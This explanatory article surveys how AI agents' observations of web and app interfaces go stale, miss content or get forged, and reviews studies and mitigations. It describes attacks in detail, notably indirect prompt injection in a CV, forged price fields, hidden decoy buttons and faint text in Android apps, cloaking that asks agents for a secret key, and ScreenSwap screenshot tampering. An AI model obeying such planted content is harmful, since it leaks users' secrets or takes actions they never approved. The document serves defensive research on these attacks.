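# How AI agents' observations go stale, miss things or get forged, and what to record about them

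## What an agent observes, and how it differs from the state of the system

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by acting on other software, for example by clicking buttons in a browser, editing files, querying databases or sending messages. Tools connect the model to that software. They capture the contents of a screen or a file, pass them to the model and carry out the action it picks. The model has no direct contact with the software and works from these observations. Each observation covers part of the system at one moment and reaches the model by one route.

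Agents can fail when their snapshot of a system doesn't match its actual state. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 335 confirmed failures in 40 open-source agents that operate graphical interfaces. In 88 of them, the problem began with the observation, when tools gave the agent evidence about the interface that was missing, out of date or tied to the wrong target. Of all 335 failures, 119 led to wrong behaviour without a crash or error to stop the run. These counts are not failure rates, because once the researchers had confirmed a mistake in one application, they looked for it in the other 39.

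### The agent loop and the agent context

An agent runs in a loop. It observes, the model selects an action that should make progress toward the goal, the tools perform the action, and the agent observes again to check the result. The loop repeats until the task is complete, the agent can make no progress, or the model ends it.

At each turn, the model chooses what to do using only the agent context, which is everything it reads before choosing. According to Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, the context begins with the system prompt, in which the developer describes the available tools and how the agent should behave, followed by the user's request. Each tool call then adds a response, as text or as an image, and old observations remain alongside new ones. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, write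 the context as a sequence (p, a1, o1, a2, o2, …), where p is the prompt, each a is an action and each o is the resulting observation.

In most current systems, nothing in that sequence updates itself. Liu and colleagues showed this with a coding agent that maintained a small shop. The agent read in a configuration file that free shipping began at an order value of 100. The value in the file then changed to 50, outside the agent's view. When asked whether an order of 60 qualified, the agent answered no, because its context still contained the old value and not the new one.

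Agent designs differ in how much of the past they keep. In two 2026 studies of web agents, *Read More, Think More* varies the number of past observations in the context, while *TimeWarp* keeps only the newest observation and the model's own earlier responses, because several full pages can overflow the context or confuse the model. Dropping old observations removes an old price from the context, but the model's earlier remark that the price was acceptable may remain. Such errors can also surface late. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives an example, not a measurement, in which an out-of-date memory record enters at step 3 and causes a failure at step 18.

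### One state, many possible observations

The standard formal description separates the state of the system, s, from the agent's observation, o, which an observation function produces from the state: o = O(s). The full model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action, and "partially observable" means that the agent has to act without reading the state itself. For the screenshot-based agents in *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), s is the entire configuration of the computer, including the operating system, the internal state of each application and the contents of the disk, and o is just the picture on the screen.

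On the web, it helps to divide the state further. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes persistent state, such as server data and cookies, from temporary state, such as page elements, scroll position and open tabs. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test case in which a browser agent is told to buy a ticket only if it costs at most $600, and the displayed price rises from $500 to $700 while the model is still planning. The price in the browser is temporary state, while the price the server will charge is persistent state. The agent's observation is a copy of the page, which itself holds a copy of server data that may already be outdated when the agent first looks if the page has been open for ten minutes.

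The function O discards information, so many states can produce the same observation. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes on monitoring software as it runs, gives an example in which three facts p, r and e may hold, but the agent can detect only p and r. The agent cannot distinguish a moment when p and e both hold from one when only p holds. It also cannot distinguish two histories that yield the same sequence of observations.

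Suppose the ticket page displays $590, which could be the full price or the price before a $45 fee added at checkout. The agent should buy in the first case and decline in the second, but if its context is identical in both, it cannot tell them apart by reasoning alone. A good model can still account for a possible fee by opening the checkout page before buying, which gives it a new observation that distinguishes the two states.

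### Four channels, four prices

Observations reach the agent by four channels, and the price of the ticket could arrive through any of them.

Page structure is the text form of a web page. Tools make it from the DOM, the browser's tree of page elements, or from the accessibility tree, which lists the roles, names and states of interface elements for screen readers. An agent can copy "$500" from this text exactly and still be wrong because the amount on the page changed to $700 after the capture.

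A screenshot shows the page as the browser draws it. Of the 40 applications that Shao and colleagues examined, 58% relied on screenshots alone, 15% on structure alone and 27% on both. A screenshot captures the layout accurately but, as *Tactile* (2026) points out, usually does not show whether a control is enabled, selected or focused. It also leaves out anything beyond the edge of the window. If the booking fee is below that edge, the agent sees an accurate price that is less than the total.

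A tool response is what a program returns when the agent calls it, such as a list of fares from a travel service. It often contains both values that the service generated and text that outsiders wrote. A dishonest seller could word a ticket's description so that part of it reads like a separate, cheaper fare.

Memory consists of notes the agent saved earlier, in this task or a previous one. A note such as "The ticket costs $500" may have been true when the agent wrote it but not now, and it may have no date.

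Each of these errors could also occur in other sources. A travel service can return an old fare, and a seller's text can reach the agent through the page structure or end up in its memory.

### Stale, incomplete and injected observations

An observation is *stale* when it no longer matches what a fresh reading of the same source would return. In the formal definition by Liu and colleagues, a result the agent read from resource R at step i is stale at a later step j if it is still in the context and reading R again would return something different. This definition compares two readings of the source, not a reading and the truth. Software can therefore test for staleness by reading again, but the test can't detect a wrong value that the source returns both times. If the travel service keeps serving yesterday's fare from a saved copy after the airline has raised its price, a second call returns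 the same fare, and the first response does not count as stale.

Every observation leaves out part of the state, but it is *incomplete* only when the missing part bears on the next action. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) cites WebArena, a widely used set of test websites, where agents see only the tab in focus or a limited stretch of the page and have to piece together the rest from their history. Shao and colleagues describe such a failure in the web agent SeeAct. The agent needed a table's "topics" column, which was off to the side and would have appeared if it had scrolled horizontally. Instead, SeeAct repeatedly concluded that nothing on the page matched, and stopped.

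*Injected* content is content that an attacker placed where the agent would read it, in order to change what the agent does or believes.

Each of the three failures can occur without the others. An agent can read a seller's entire listing a split second before it buys and still take in a forged price. An authentic value can also be old. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 225 elements on 38 live websites whose value in the page structure disagreed with the value on the screen, with no editing by the researchers. Among them were tickers, clocks and counters whose captured structure was out of date within seconds, though no attacker had touched the pages. The researchers' crawler was searching for such cases, so the count shows that they occur on ordinary sites but not how common they are. SeeAct's table was neither old nor forged. The failures can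 also combine, as when an agent saves a planted price to memory and the site later deletes the listing.

An observation can be stale, incomplete or forged, and these problems are independent, so fixing one may not fix the others. An agent that reloads a page will see the current price instead of a stale one, but if the price was forged, it will see the same forged price again. Scrolling down will show the agent a fee it had missed, but not who wrote the listing.

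Faults in the tools themselves don't fit any of the three categories. Shao and colleagues found that a tool in the desktop agent Clevrr-Computer reported a screen size of 1920 by 1080 regardless of the actual display. Calling the tool again would return the same size, and no attacker was involved.

### Indirect prompt injection

Injected content works because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. This is *indirect* prompt injection, because the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something it will later process. The model predicts the next token (a word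 or piece of a word) without any internal boundary between instructions and data, so David C doubts that developers will ever eliminate the problem. Choi and colleagues divide it into two forms. In *instruction injection*, the model treats the attacker's text as a command and drops the user's task. In *agent data injection*, it treats the text as a trustworthy fact, such as the sender of an email, and continues the user's task with false information. In the ticket example, a listing that tells the agent to buy at any price would be instruction injection. A listing that imitates the service's own price field would be agent data injection; the agent would compare the false price with $600, as the user asked, and buy a ticket that costs more. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack by its "malicious instructions", which fits only the first form. A later OpenAI post, *Designing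 AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), comes closer to the second when it compares detecting a well-developed attack to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

### Provenance and visibility scope

The string "$500" looks the same whether it is current or a week old, whether or not it includes the fee, and no matter who wrote it. To tell these cases apart, the agent or the software around it also needs information about the observation.

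*Provenance* is the record of where a piece of information came from, when the agent obtained it and what has happened to it since. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes a research assistant that logs its own work, treats provenance as the answer to two questions about any file the agent produces: where did it come from, and could one obtain it again? The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, has an established vocabulary for recording this, called PROV. As *Soei* (2026) summarises it, PROV links entities (things such as a file or a value), activities (such as a tool call) and agents (whoever bears responsibility) by relations such as "was generated by", "was attributed to" and "was derived from". For example, a price in the agent's memory might derive from a tool response that a call to the travel service generated on Tuesday and that contained text attributable to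 the seller.

Provenance helps with two of the three failures, staleness and injection. The time of a reading gives a reason to suspect that it is stale but doesn't settle the matter, since a price from Tuesday may still hold and one from four seconds ago may have changed. Attribution helps detect injection because it separates the service's words from the seller's, but it doesn't guarantee that the content is correct, since the service's own fields can contain mistakes.

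Incompleteness calls for a different record, the observation's *visibility scope*. This is a descriptive phrase, not an established term, for the part of the system state that the observation could have shown, given the viewport (the visible part of the page), the permissions, the page of results, the account and the time. The scope matters most when an agent concludes that something is absent. "There is no cheaper ticket" is poorly supported if the agent saw only the first of twelve pages of results, as is "there is no fee" if the screenshot ended above the site's list of fees. If the scope is recorded, software can treat both statements as claims about only the part that the agent saw, and send the agent to read the rest before it pays.

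## What page structure and screenshots each leave out

Several programs process a web page before a model reads it as text, and each can remove or add content. A screenshot involves fewer steps but also leaves things out, mostly different things. When an agent doesn't find a fee or a button, what it can conclude depends on how its tools captured the page.

### From HTML to the text the model reads

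A server sends a page as HTML, a text file of nested elements. The browser parses the file into the DOM and runs the page's scripts. The scripts can add, change or remove elements, so the DOM may contain prices and menus that the original file lacked. The browser computes the accessibility tree from the DOM and the page's styling. A tool then turns the DOM or the tree into text, usually shortens it, and puts it in the agent's context.

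*Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) follows one form field, a box labelled "Total Weight (kg)", through these steps. Vardanyan founded FillApp, which makes a browser agent, and writes from a year of experience operating one. The field takes up more than 100 lines of HTML, most of them wrappers and decoration. The accessibility tree reduces it to two lines, a heading and a text box, each with a reference number that the agent can use to act on it.

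The tree's wording also differs from the screen's. The screen marks the field as required with an asterisk, but the tree has the words "Required question", which the page's developers attached to the asterisk for screen readers. The tree omits the placeholder "Your answer" because the HTML hides it from screen readers. It also gives the box the description "This is a required question", from a separate element that the HTML links to the box.

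Whether hidden text reaches the model depends on how the page hides it and which representation the tool reads. An element hidden with `display: none` stays in the DOM, but browsers normally leave it out of the accessibility tree. White text on a white background stays in both. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that reads the DOM may get content that is hidden, off-screen or visually played down for human users. This can help the agent, which may find a booking fee at the bottom of the ticket page without scrolling. But many sites load further items only when the visitor scrolls, and until then those items are in neither the page structure nor the screenshot.

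Page structure can leave out content that is visible on the screen. An embedded frame holds a separate document with its own DOM, often from another site, such as a payment form inside a shop's page. A tool that reads only the outer document records that the frame exists but not what it contains. Google Sheets, Figma and Canva draw most of their interface on a canvas, an area of the page that the browser treats as a picture. Vardanyan notes that the items drawn on a canvas don't appear as individual elements in the DOM or the accessibility tree.

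Whether the tree is complete also depends on which interface the tool uses to read it. *ScaleCUA* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) captured screens and their structure on six platforms to train agents. The standard Windows interface returned an incomplete tree for the code editor PyCharm, but an interface made for Java programs returned all of it. On macOS, the tree for System Settings omitted the controls in the right-hand pane, so the researchers ran image-recognition software on the screenshot to find them.

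### What the filters remove and add

Raw trees are long and repetitive, so tools filter them. The filters that Liu, Xie and colleagues describe show how much can disappear at this stage:

- On web pages, the filter drops elements that the styling makes invisible, and it checks whether each element is the topmost one at its centre point.
- On Ubuntu, it drops headings, paragraphs and sections, because users rarely click on them.
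- On Windows, it drops controls whose names match a word list that includes "close" and "save", so that the program exploring the application doesn't interrupt its own run.
- On Android, it drops very small controls and builds each label from at most the first ten words of an element's text.

These rules suit the researchers, who wanted to collect things an agent could click and accept losing some valid elements to reduce noise. Their own agents work from screenshots alone. The same rules would be risky for an agent deciding whether to buy a ticket, because they would remove a fee stated in a paragraph and could drop "plus $45 at checkout" from a label by cutting it to ten words.

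Filters can also add information. On macOS, the researchers' software infers labels for buttons and text fields from the text around them. In the final list, an inferred label looks the same as one a developer wrote.

### Covered elements and missing labels

The accessibility tree often doesn't reliably show which element is on top. When an Android app opens a dialog, the controls beneath it can remain in the captured structure even though nobody can tap them. Liu, Xie and colleagues call these "ghost" targets. They reduced the problem by switching to a capture tool that removes elements it recognises as covered. On the web, Vardanyan describes agents that click on the page behind a dialog because the structure lists both layers together.

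The best-known measurement of such mismatches comes from CLAY, a 2022 project in which people re-annotated screens from Rico, a 2017 collection of Android screens. According to Zhang and colleagues, 10.6% of the structure nodes in CLAY had no valid visual counterpart, and 37.4% of the screens contained at least one such node. The apps are now several years old, and the annotations contain errors. When Zhang and colleagues used CLAY's flags in their own tests, they scored only elements that human checkers unanimously confirmed were absent from the screen.

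An element can also be present in the tree without a usable name. A magnifying-glass icon has no text, so the tree can convey its purpose only if the developer supplied a description. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how often such descriptions exist in two datasets that researchers use to train and test agents. Rico has 66,261 screens from more than 9,300 free apps. AndroidControl, from 2024, records people carrying out tasks on Android, and the study used half of its files, with 49,822 screens. Together, these screens contained 17.4 million elements.

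In the study, an element needs a description if it shows no text and is either an image or something a user can operate. Containers and embedded web views are exempt. Coverage is the share of the elements needing a description that have one:

| Type of element | Rico (2017) | AndroidControl (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| All elements needing a description | 17.74% | 57.27% |
| Buttons | 45.28% | 72.26% |
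| Images | 9.62% | 58.42% |
| Input controls (text fields, checkboxes, switches) | 2.20% | 27.21% |

Input controls have the lowest coverage of any type in both collections, although a mistake there can put the wrong data in a form. Some have a hint, such as "Enter your email", that can serve as a name. Counting hints as names raises input coverage in AndroidControl to 30.99%. Rico does not record hints.

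These figures overstate the need for descriptions, because the tree doesn't show which images are decorative and so need none. The figures also don't show that apps improved between 2017 and 2024, because the two collections differ in how their makers chose the apps and captured the screens, and in the version of Android. Some of the existing descriptions are useless. Placeholders, such as the word "button" on a button, made up 10.25% of the descriptions in Rico and 1.95% of those in AndroidControl.

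Tests built from such recordings may understate the problem, because an agent would meet better-labelled icons in them than on the screens overall. Among tappable graphics without text, those that people touched in AndroidControl had descriptions 9.0 percentage points more often than the others on the same screens. About 3.5 points of this difference came from which element people touched on a screen, and the rest from which screens the tasks led to. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich ran no agents, so their study doesn't show how many errors missing descriptions cause. They also found no link between the coverage on an app's first screen and the length of the human demonstration, which is unsurprising because the people could see the icons.

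### What a screenshot misses

A screenshot shows what is on top, so if a dialog covers the "Buy" button, it shows the dialog. But a screenshot usually captures only the viewport. The browser tool in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), for example, captures the viewport, and the agent scrolls with a separate tool, which moves 600 pixels by default. If the booking fee is 2,000 pixels below the window's edge, the agent needs four default scrolls and a new screenshot to read it.

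Small details can cause errors even inside the viewport. Vardanyan's example is a date picker with day cells 24 pixels wide. In October 2025, Vardanyan tested OpenAI's Atlas browser on such calendars, and its agent often failed to select the right day, sometimes after several minutes of trying. Vardanyan inferred from its behaviour that Atlas worked from screenshots. The test predates the current models, and Vardanyan doesn't report the number of attempts. Some tools draw a numbered box over every clickable element so that the model can answer "click 5", but on a dense calendar the numbers overlap and make the screenshot unreadable.

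The software that takes a screenshot can also leave things out. Selenium and Playwright, two widely used programs for automating browsers, capture the web page but not the browser around it. Liu, Xie and colleagues found that these screenshots omit native interface parts, which the browser or operating system draws outside the DOM. Some of these, such as right-click menus, appear when the user asks for them. Others, such as dialogs and dropdown lists, can appear in the middle of a task. An agent may click on a dropdown for the ticket class, receive a screenshot in which nothing has opened, and conclude that the click failed.

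The researchers' workaround changes the page so that the screenshot can include the missing parts. For a dropdown, a script expands the list inside the page. For a dialog, their software copies the contents, dismisses the real dialog and inserts a replica whose buttons do nothing. The agent can then read the message, but only after the browser has closed the real dialog. They recommend running web tasks in a full desktop instead, where a screenshot of the whole screen includes the browser's own menus and dialogs.

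When an agent receives both structure and a screenshot, the two can disagree because they are captured at slightly different times. Liu, Xie and colleagues describe a video player whose controls disappear after the software reads the structure but before it takes the screenshot. They wait for the page to settle and keep the cursor over the video so that the controls stay visible, but they still consider changing content a core problem. Zhang and colleagues found that models often follow the structure when the two captures disagree.

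### When a person and an agent look at the same phone

In *When Agents See Differently*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether an app can show an agent something that its user doesn't notice, which would make watching the screen a less reliable way to catch the agent's mistakes. In their scenario, the attacker publishes the app and adds fixed, misleading content before release, without knowing what users will ask. The attacker doesn't need to detect whether an agent is present.

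The researchers hid the content in three ways. They put text in accessibility descriptions, which agents read but sighted users normally don't. They placed a decoy button under the phone's camera cutout, which partly covers the button on compatible devices, though screenshots still include it. They also wrote text in nearly the same colour as its background, so the difference is in the pixels but is hard for people to see.

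They tested five agent frameworks with three models on 546 tasks in 13 Android apps. An attack succeeded if the agent selected the decoy. In the static test, they edited the observation directly and counted only the agent's first action. In the dynamic test, they ran modified apps on phones or emulators and allowed five steps. The average success rates were 77.4% in the static test and 67.2% in the dynamic one. Three of the five frameworks read only text, so these averages give more weight to attacks through accessibility descriptions. AppAgent, the one framework that used screenshots alone, selected the decoy in 56% to 84% of the dynamic runs, depending on the model and the type of task.

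Li and colleagues also tested whether 195 people could see the low-contrast text. Nine used the app on their own phones and 186 answered a questionnaire about screenshots. Nobody noticed the text unprompted. When told where to look, 37.1% of the questionnaire group still could not see it, and 35.5% could not see it even at six times magnification. A person who later reviews an agent's saved screenshots may therefore miss this kind of manipulation.

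The study tested no dedicated defence, but it did vary how much the model reasoned before acting, using one agent (AutoDroid) and one model (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). More reasoning made the attacks more successful. On tasks that the app supported, their dynamic success rate rose from 43.3% at the lowest reasoning setting to 79.1% at the highest. Li and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may lead the model to treat the planted text as evidence repeatedly. They propose warning the model in its system prompt, training it on such attacks, or blurring and shrinking screenshots so that faint text disappears. Blurring could also erase small text that the agent needs, and it wouldn't affect accessibility descriptions, which reach the model as text.

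### Pages that depend on who asks

Two visitors can request the same address and receive different pages. A ticket site may show a discount only to members, or add a tax only in some countries. An administrator's list of orders may include rows that an ordinary account cannot open. Liu, Xie and colleagues chose not to test their agents on live websites partly for this reason. Researchers outside the United States ran into access restrictions, and different VPN services, which make a connection appear to come from elsewhere, often gave different results. If an agent reports "No tickets available", that may be true only for the account and region the agent used.

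A site can also single out agents. Kang and colleagues built a website that recorded the timing of each visitor's requests, how its software set up the encrypted connection, the headers it sent, and its mouse and keyboard activity. They compared six agent systems, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with human visitors and traditional web crawlers. A simple classifier that combined these signals identified every type of visitor with 100% accuracy. Accuracy could be lower on the open web, because the test used one site and gave every visitor the same instructions. Sites may not need such methods, though, because some companies publish their agents' identifiers.

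A site that recognises an agent can serve it a different version of the page, which is called *cloaking*. Search spammers and phishing sites have long used cloaking to show harmless pages to crawlers and security scanners. In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) tested the reverse at the software company JFrog, with the harmful page shown to the agent. An internal website served ordinary programming documentation to people, but when it detected an agent it served a page with instructions to authenticate first by providing a secret key stored on the user's computer. Zychlinski sent the coding assistant Cursor to the site, running it with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reports that the attack succeeded in all cases.

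This was a small demonstration on a site built for the purpose, and Zychlinski does not state the number of runs. It shows that the method can work, but nobody has measured how many public sites use it. Sites may also treat agents differently to protect their content. Kang and colleagues note that some serve misleading content to bots they detect, to deter unauthorised copying.

Reloading the page does not reveal cloaking, because the site recognises the agent again and returns the same version. A user who opens the link to check sees the harmless page. To detect cloaking, software has to request the page again through a client that the site does not identify as an agent, then check whether any differences have an ordinary cause, such as regional pricing.

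### The visibility scope of each channel

The table divides page structure and screenshots by capture method because the method determines what each leaves out. Each row applies only to the account, region and client that made the request.

| Channel | What it can show | What it cannot show | What follows if something is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page structure: DOM text | Text and elements loaded in the page, including hidden and off-screen ones | Canvas contents, unread frames, items not yet loaded, native menus | The captured document did not hold it as text; the page may still display it in an image, canvas or frame |
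| Page structure: accessibility tree | Roles, names and states, often including off-screen controls | The purpose of unlabelled controls, some system panels, reliable layering | Very little; the control may exist without a name or an entry in the tree |
| Page structure: filtered text | Whatever passes the tool's filters | Whatever the filters remove, which may include paragraphs and small controls | Nothing, unless the filter rules are known |
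| Screenshot from browser automation | The drawn page inside the viewport, with overlaps | Off-screen content, native dropdowns and dialogs | It was not legibly drawn in that part of the page at that moment |
| Screenshot of the whole desktop | The visible screen, including the browser's menus and dialogs | Off-screen content, covered windows | It was not legibly visible on the screen at that moment |
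| Tool response | What the service returned for that request | Anything cut off, filtered out or beyond the account's permissions | The returned part did not contain it |
| Memory | What the agent saved | Later changes, and anything it did not save | The agent has no saved note of it; the system may still contain it |

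## Which source an agent believes when structure and pixels disagree

In a July 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues gave models a page structure and a screenshot with different values for the same element. The models often reported the value in the structure, even when they could read the one in the screenshot correctly.

### Changing one channel at a time

Each test item, or *probe*, consists of a real screenshot, the matching page structure and a multiple-choice question about one element. In one probe, a control reads "Reservations" in the screenshot. The researchers change its text to "Budget Truck" only in the structure. If a model answers "Reservations" before the edit and "Budget Truck" after it, the structure must have determined the answer, because nothing else changed.

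The researchers also run probes with one or both channels missing. Giving the model only the screenshot tests whether it can read the element, and giving it only the structure tests whether it can find the value in the text. With neither, the model can only guess. In another version, the researchers leave the structure true and draw the false value into the screenshot. Software scores every answer by matching it to an option, and the correct option is always the value on the screen.

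The 735 probes consist of:

- 230 edited conflicts: 120 about text on web pages, 50 about icons and other non-text controls in Android apps, and 60 about icons and labels in desktop programs
- 225 unedited disagreements from 38 live websites
- 250 Android elements that may be in the structure but not on the screen
- 30 ordinary visible Android controls, for comparison

If an edited value is too odd, the result might not apply to real pages. The researchers therefore compared their web edits with disagreements on live sites, using five measures of how much two strings differ. On each measure, at least 93% of the edits fell within the range covering the middle 90% of the natural disagreements.

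### The Perception-Fusion Gap

The study's main measure is the *Perception-Fusion Gap*, the share of probes that a model answers with the conflicting structural value when it receives both the screenshot and the structural data. The share is calculated only over probes that the model reads correctly from the screenshot alone.

Suppose a model reads 90 of 100 probes correctly from the screenshot. When it also receives a conflicting structure, it gives the structural value on 45 of those 90 and on 9 of the other 10. The gap is 45/90, or 0.50, rather than 54/100, because it excludes the 10 probes the model misread. A model that can't read the screen has a good reason to use the structure.

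| Model | Web text: correct from screenshot alone | Web text: Perception-Fusion Gap | Android icons and controls: followed pixels | Live pages: followed outdated structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 93% | 0.51 | 96% | Not tested |
| gpt-4o | 92% | 0.69 | 98% | Not tested |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 90% | 0.57 | 42% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 0.30 | 96% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85% | 0.71 | 98% | 76% |
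| InternVL3-8B | 89% | 0.75 | 80% | 88% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92% | 0.45 | 40% | 45% |

Two people saw both the screenshot and the structure for 120 of the edited probes. They chose the structural value about 3% of the time, so the questions were not very ambiguous.

A model might pass the screenshot test by guessing from the rest of the page. To rule this out, the researchers recalculated the gap for the four open-weight models (the last four in the table), using only probes that each model could answer from a tight crop around the element. The largest change was an increase from 0.71 to 0.77.

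Models are sometimes right to use the structure. When the researchers blurred the element until it was unreadable, two models scored 54% and 59% from the image, close to chance on a two-option question. With a truthful structure added, they scored 95% and 100%. The problem is that models also rely on the structure when the screen is clear.

Most models followed the pixels when asked for the type of an Android control, such as icon or switch. The exceptions were gpt-5.4-nano, the smallest of the OpenAI models, and OS-Atlas, whose developers trained it to act on lists of interface elements. The pattern was weaker on desktop programs. InternVL3 followed the structure on 80% of the desktop probes, and on 74% after the researchers removed probes with disputed labels.

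### Outdated values on live pages

On the live websites, some disagreements came from descriptive labels, such as an accessibility label whose wording differs from the button's visible text. The models gave the structural wording in at most 8% of these cases. They reported the outdated structural value in 38% to 88% of the other cases, which involved the stale tickers, clocks and counters. A stale price is harder to dismiss than a description because it looks exactly like the answer the question asks for.

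The stale result comes from only 42 probes on 11 sites, so the percentages are imprecise. InternVL3's figure is 88%, but the lower bound of its 95% confidence interval is 75%. AI models rather than people checked the labels on the live-site probes.

People checked the Android elements that might be missing from the screen, and two of them agreed that 114 were absent. Given both structure and pixels, Qwen2.5-VL reported 99% of these as visible, InternVL3 94% and OS-Atlas 75%. Qwen3-VL did so for only 19%, although it was among the worst on web text. A model can therefore detect missing elements well and still copy the wrong text for elements that are present.

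### Removing the conflicting value

The researchers next tested which part of the structure drives the answer. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. In Qwen2.5-VL, they set only the embeddings of the tokens that spelled the false value to zero. In 63% of the web-text cases where the model had followed the structure, its answer switched to the value on the screen. Zeroing the same number of random structure tokens switched only 3%. The same edit switched 56% of such answers in OS-Atlas and 30% in InternVL3, against 5% and 8% for random tokens. The tokens that spell the false value therefore explain much of the effect in the first two models, but less of it in InternVL3.

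OpenAI does not give outsiders access to gpt-5.4's embeddings, so the researchers varied its prompt instead. The model normally followed the structure on 55% of the web-text conflicts. That share fell to 24% when the screenshot came first, and to 8% with a warning that the structure might be stale. An instruction to treat the screenshot as authoritative cut the Perception-Fusion Gap from 0.51 to 0.05.

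### From a wrong answer to a failed task

In another experiment, agents had to click an element with a given label in a real browser or an Android emulator. The researchers swapped the text of two elements in the structure but kept the screenshot and all coordinates correct. In 80% to 100% of cases, three open-weight models clicked the element that had the label in the altered structure. Without the swap, they clicked the wrong element at most 5% of the time.

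These agents had to answer with an element's position in the structure's list, which tied each click to the edited text. Agents that answer with screen coordinates did much better, and two of them, UGround and Aguvis, followed the structure in only 2% to 7% of cases. But coordinates bring other errors. When Qwen2.5-VL had to give coordinates on Android, it clicked wrongly 43% of the time even when the structure and pixels agreed. It also acted on 84% of false list entries that had no counterpart on the screen.

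One wrong click often made the task fail. Each model ran 62 short browser episodes of up to six clicks, with a conflict introduced only at the first step and truthful observations after that. Agents that followed the structure at the first step recovered in 41% to 63% of cases when the task needed just one correct click, but in at most 3% when it needed two or more.

The low figure partly reflects the tasks. In 30 of the 62 episodes, the agent had to press buttons in a set order and may not have been able to undo a wrong press. An agent that opens the wrong ticket page can usually go back, so recovery could be more common on ordinary websites.

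### Four mitigations and what they cost

The researchers compared an undefended agent with three defences, using the same click tasks. The *pixel-priority prompt* tells the model to trust the screenshot. The *certificate check* crops the screenshot around the chosen element, asks whether the crop shows the target, and refuses to click if it doesn't. The *consistency gate* makes the same check but then looks for the right element:

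1. The model chooses an element from the structure's list.
2. The software uses the element's coordinates to crop the screenshot around it.
3. A model query checks whether the crop shows the target label. If it does, the click goes ahead.
4. If it doesn't, the software checks the other elements on the screen in the same way and clicks one whose pixels show the target.

Suppose the agent has to click "Economy", but the structure gives that name to a button that reads "Business" on the screen. The certificate check stops at this mismatch, while the gate goes on to find the button that visibly reads "Economy".

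The table shows the range of results across the four open-weight models when the researchers swapped two labels in the browser. The error rate includes refusals.

| Arm | Error rate | Clicked what the structure named | Refused | Extra queries per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96–100% | 93–98% | 0% | 0 |
| Pixel-priority prompt | 95–100% | 92–97% | 0% | 0 |
| Certificate check | 96–100% | 22–38% | 59–77% | 1 |
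| Consistency gate | 56–75% | 28–43% | 0% | 1.8–2.0 |

The certificate check replaces most wrong clicks with refusals, which is worthwhile before a payment but not before opening a menu. It also refuses some correct clicks. Even when the channels agreed, its error rate reached 48% on Android for one model.

Only the gate completed more tasks, but it still failed more than half of them. On crowded Android screens, it needed 3.3 to 5.5 extra queries per action, and the agents still clicked what the structure named in 55% to 77% of cases. The gate also relies on the structure's coordinates, so it offers no protection if those are wrong.

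The prompt failed here, although it worked on gpt-5.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the action format, because the agent here must still choose from the corrupted list. However, they measured the failure on smaller open-weight models, so the models themselves may explain part of the difference.

### Whether newer models do the same

The OpenAI results date from June 2026. The open-weight models have 7 to 30 billion parameters, and their results show no simple trend with size. Qwen3-VL-30B followed false text far more often than the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

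Later work touches on the question but does not repeat the test. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for computer-using agents, can supply the accessibility tree and a screenshot together, but its main results use screenshots alone. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) includes one case in which Claude Opus 4.7 checked a countdown page for faults. The DOM contained eight digit fragments where the design called for four. The DOM was accurate, but the agent concluded that it had caught the digits mid-animation and passed the page. A screenshot of the settled page would have shown the malformed digits. One case does not show how often this happens.

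### When the screenshot is wrong

Zhang and colleagues define the value on the screen as the true one. On the live pages, the crawler captured the structure before the screenshot, so the screenshot was always newer. If a tool captures them in the opposite order, a model that follows the pixels will report the outdated value. The study shows which channel determines an answer, but it doesn't justify a rule that screenshots are right.

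A screenshot can also miss a change that matters. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which someone who can already run code in the user's session activates a transparent layer over a checkout page. Screenshots from before and after are identical pixel for pixel, but the agent's click now submits the form to a different address.

Attackers can alter the screenshot itself. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an attack called ScreenSwap, which assumes that the attacker has compromised the software that passes screenshots to the model. That software swaps the images of two buttons, "Acknowledge Alert" and "Admin: Reset Credentials". A model that selects "Acknowledge Alert" in the altered screenshot would then give the coordinates of the real reset button. In the demonstration, a script clicked those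 coordinates on the real screen, and the reset dialog opened. No model took part, so the demonstration doesn't measure how often a model would choose the wrong button.

ScreenSwap would make the consistency gate steer the agent from the right button to the wrong one. Suppose the agent correctly chooses "Acknowledge Alert" from an accurate structure. The gate crops the altered screenshot, reads "Admin: Reset Credentials" and rejects the choice. It then searches for "Acknowledge Alert" and finds those words over the reset button.

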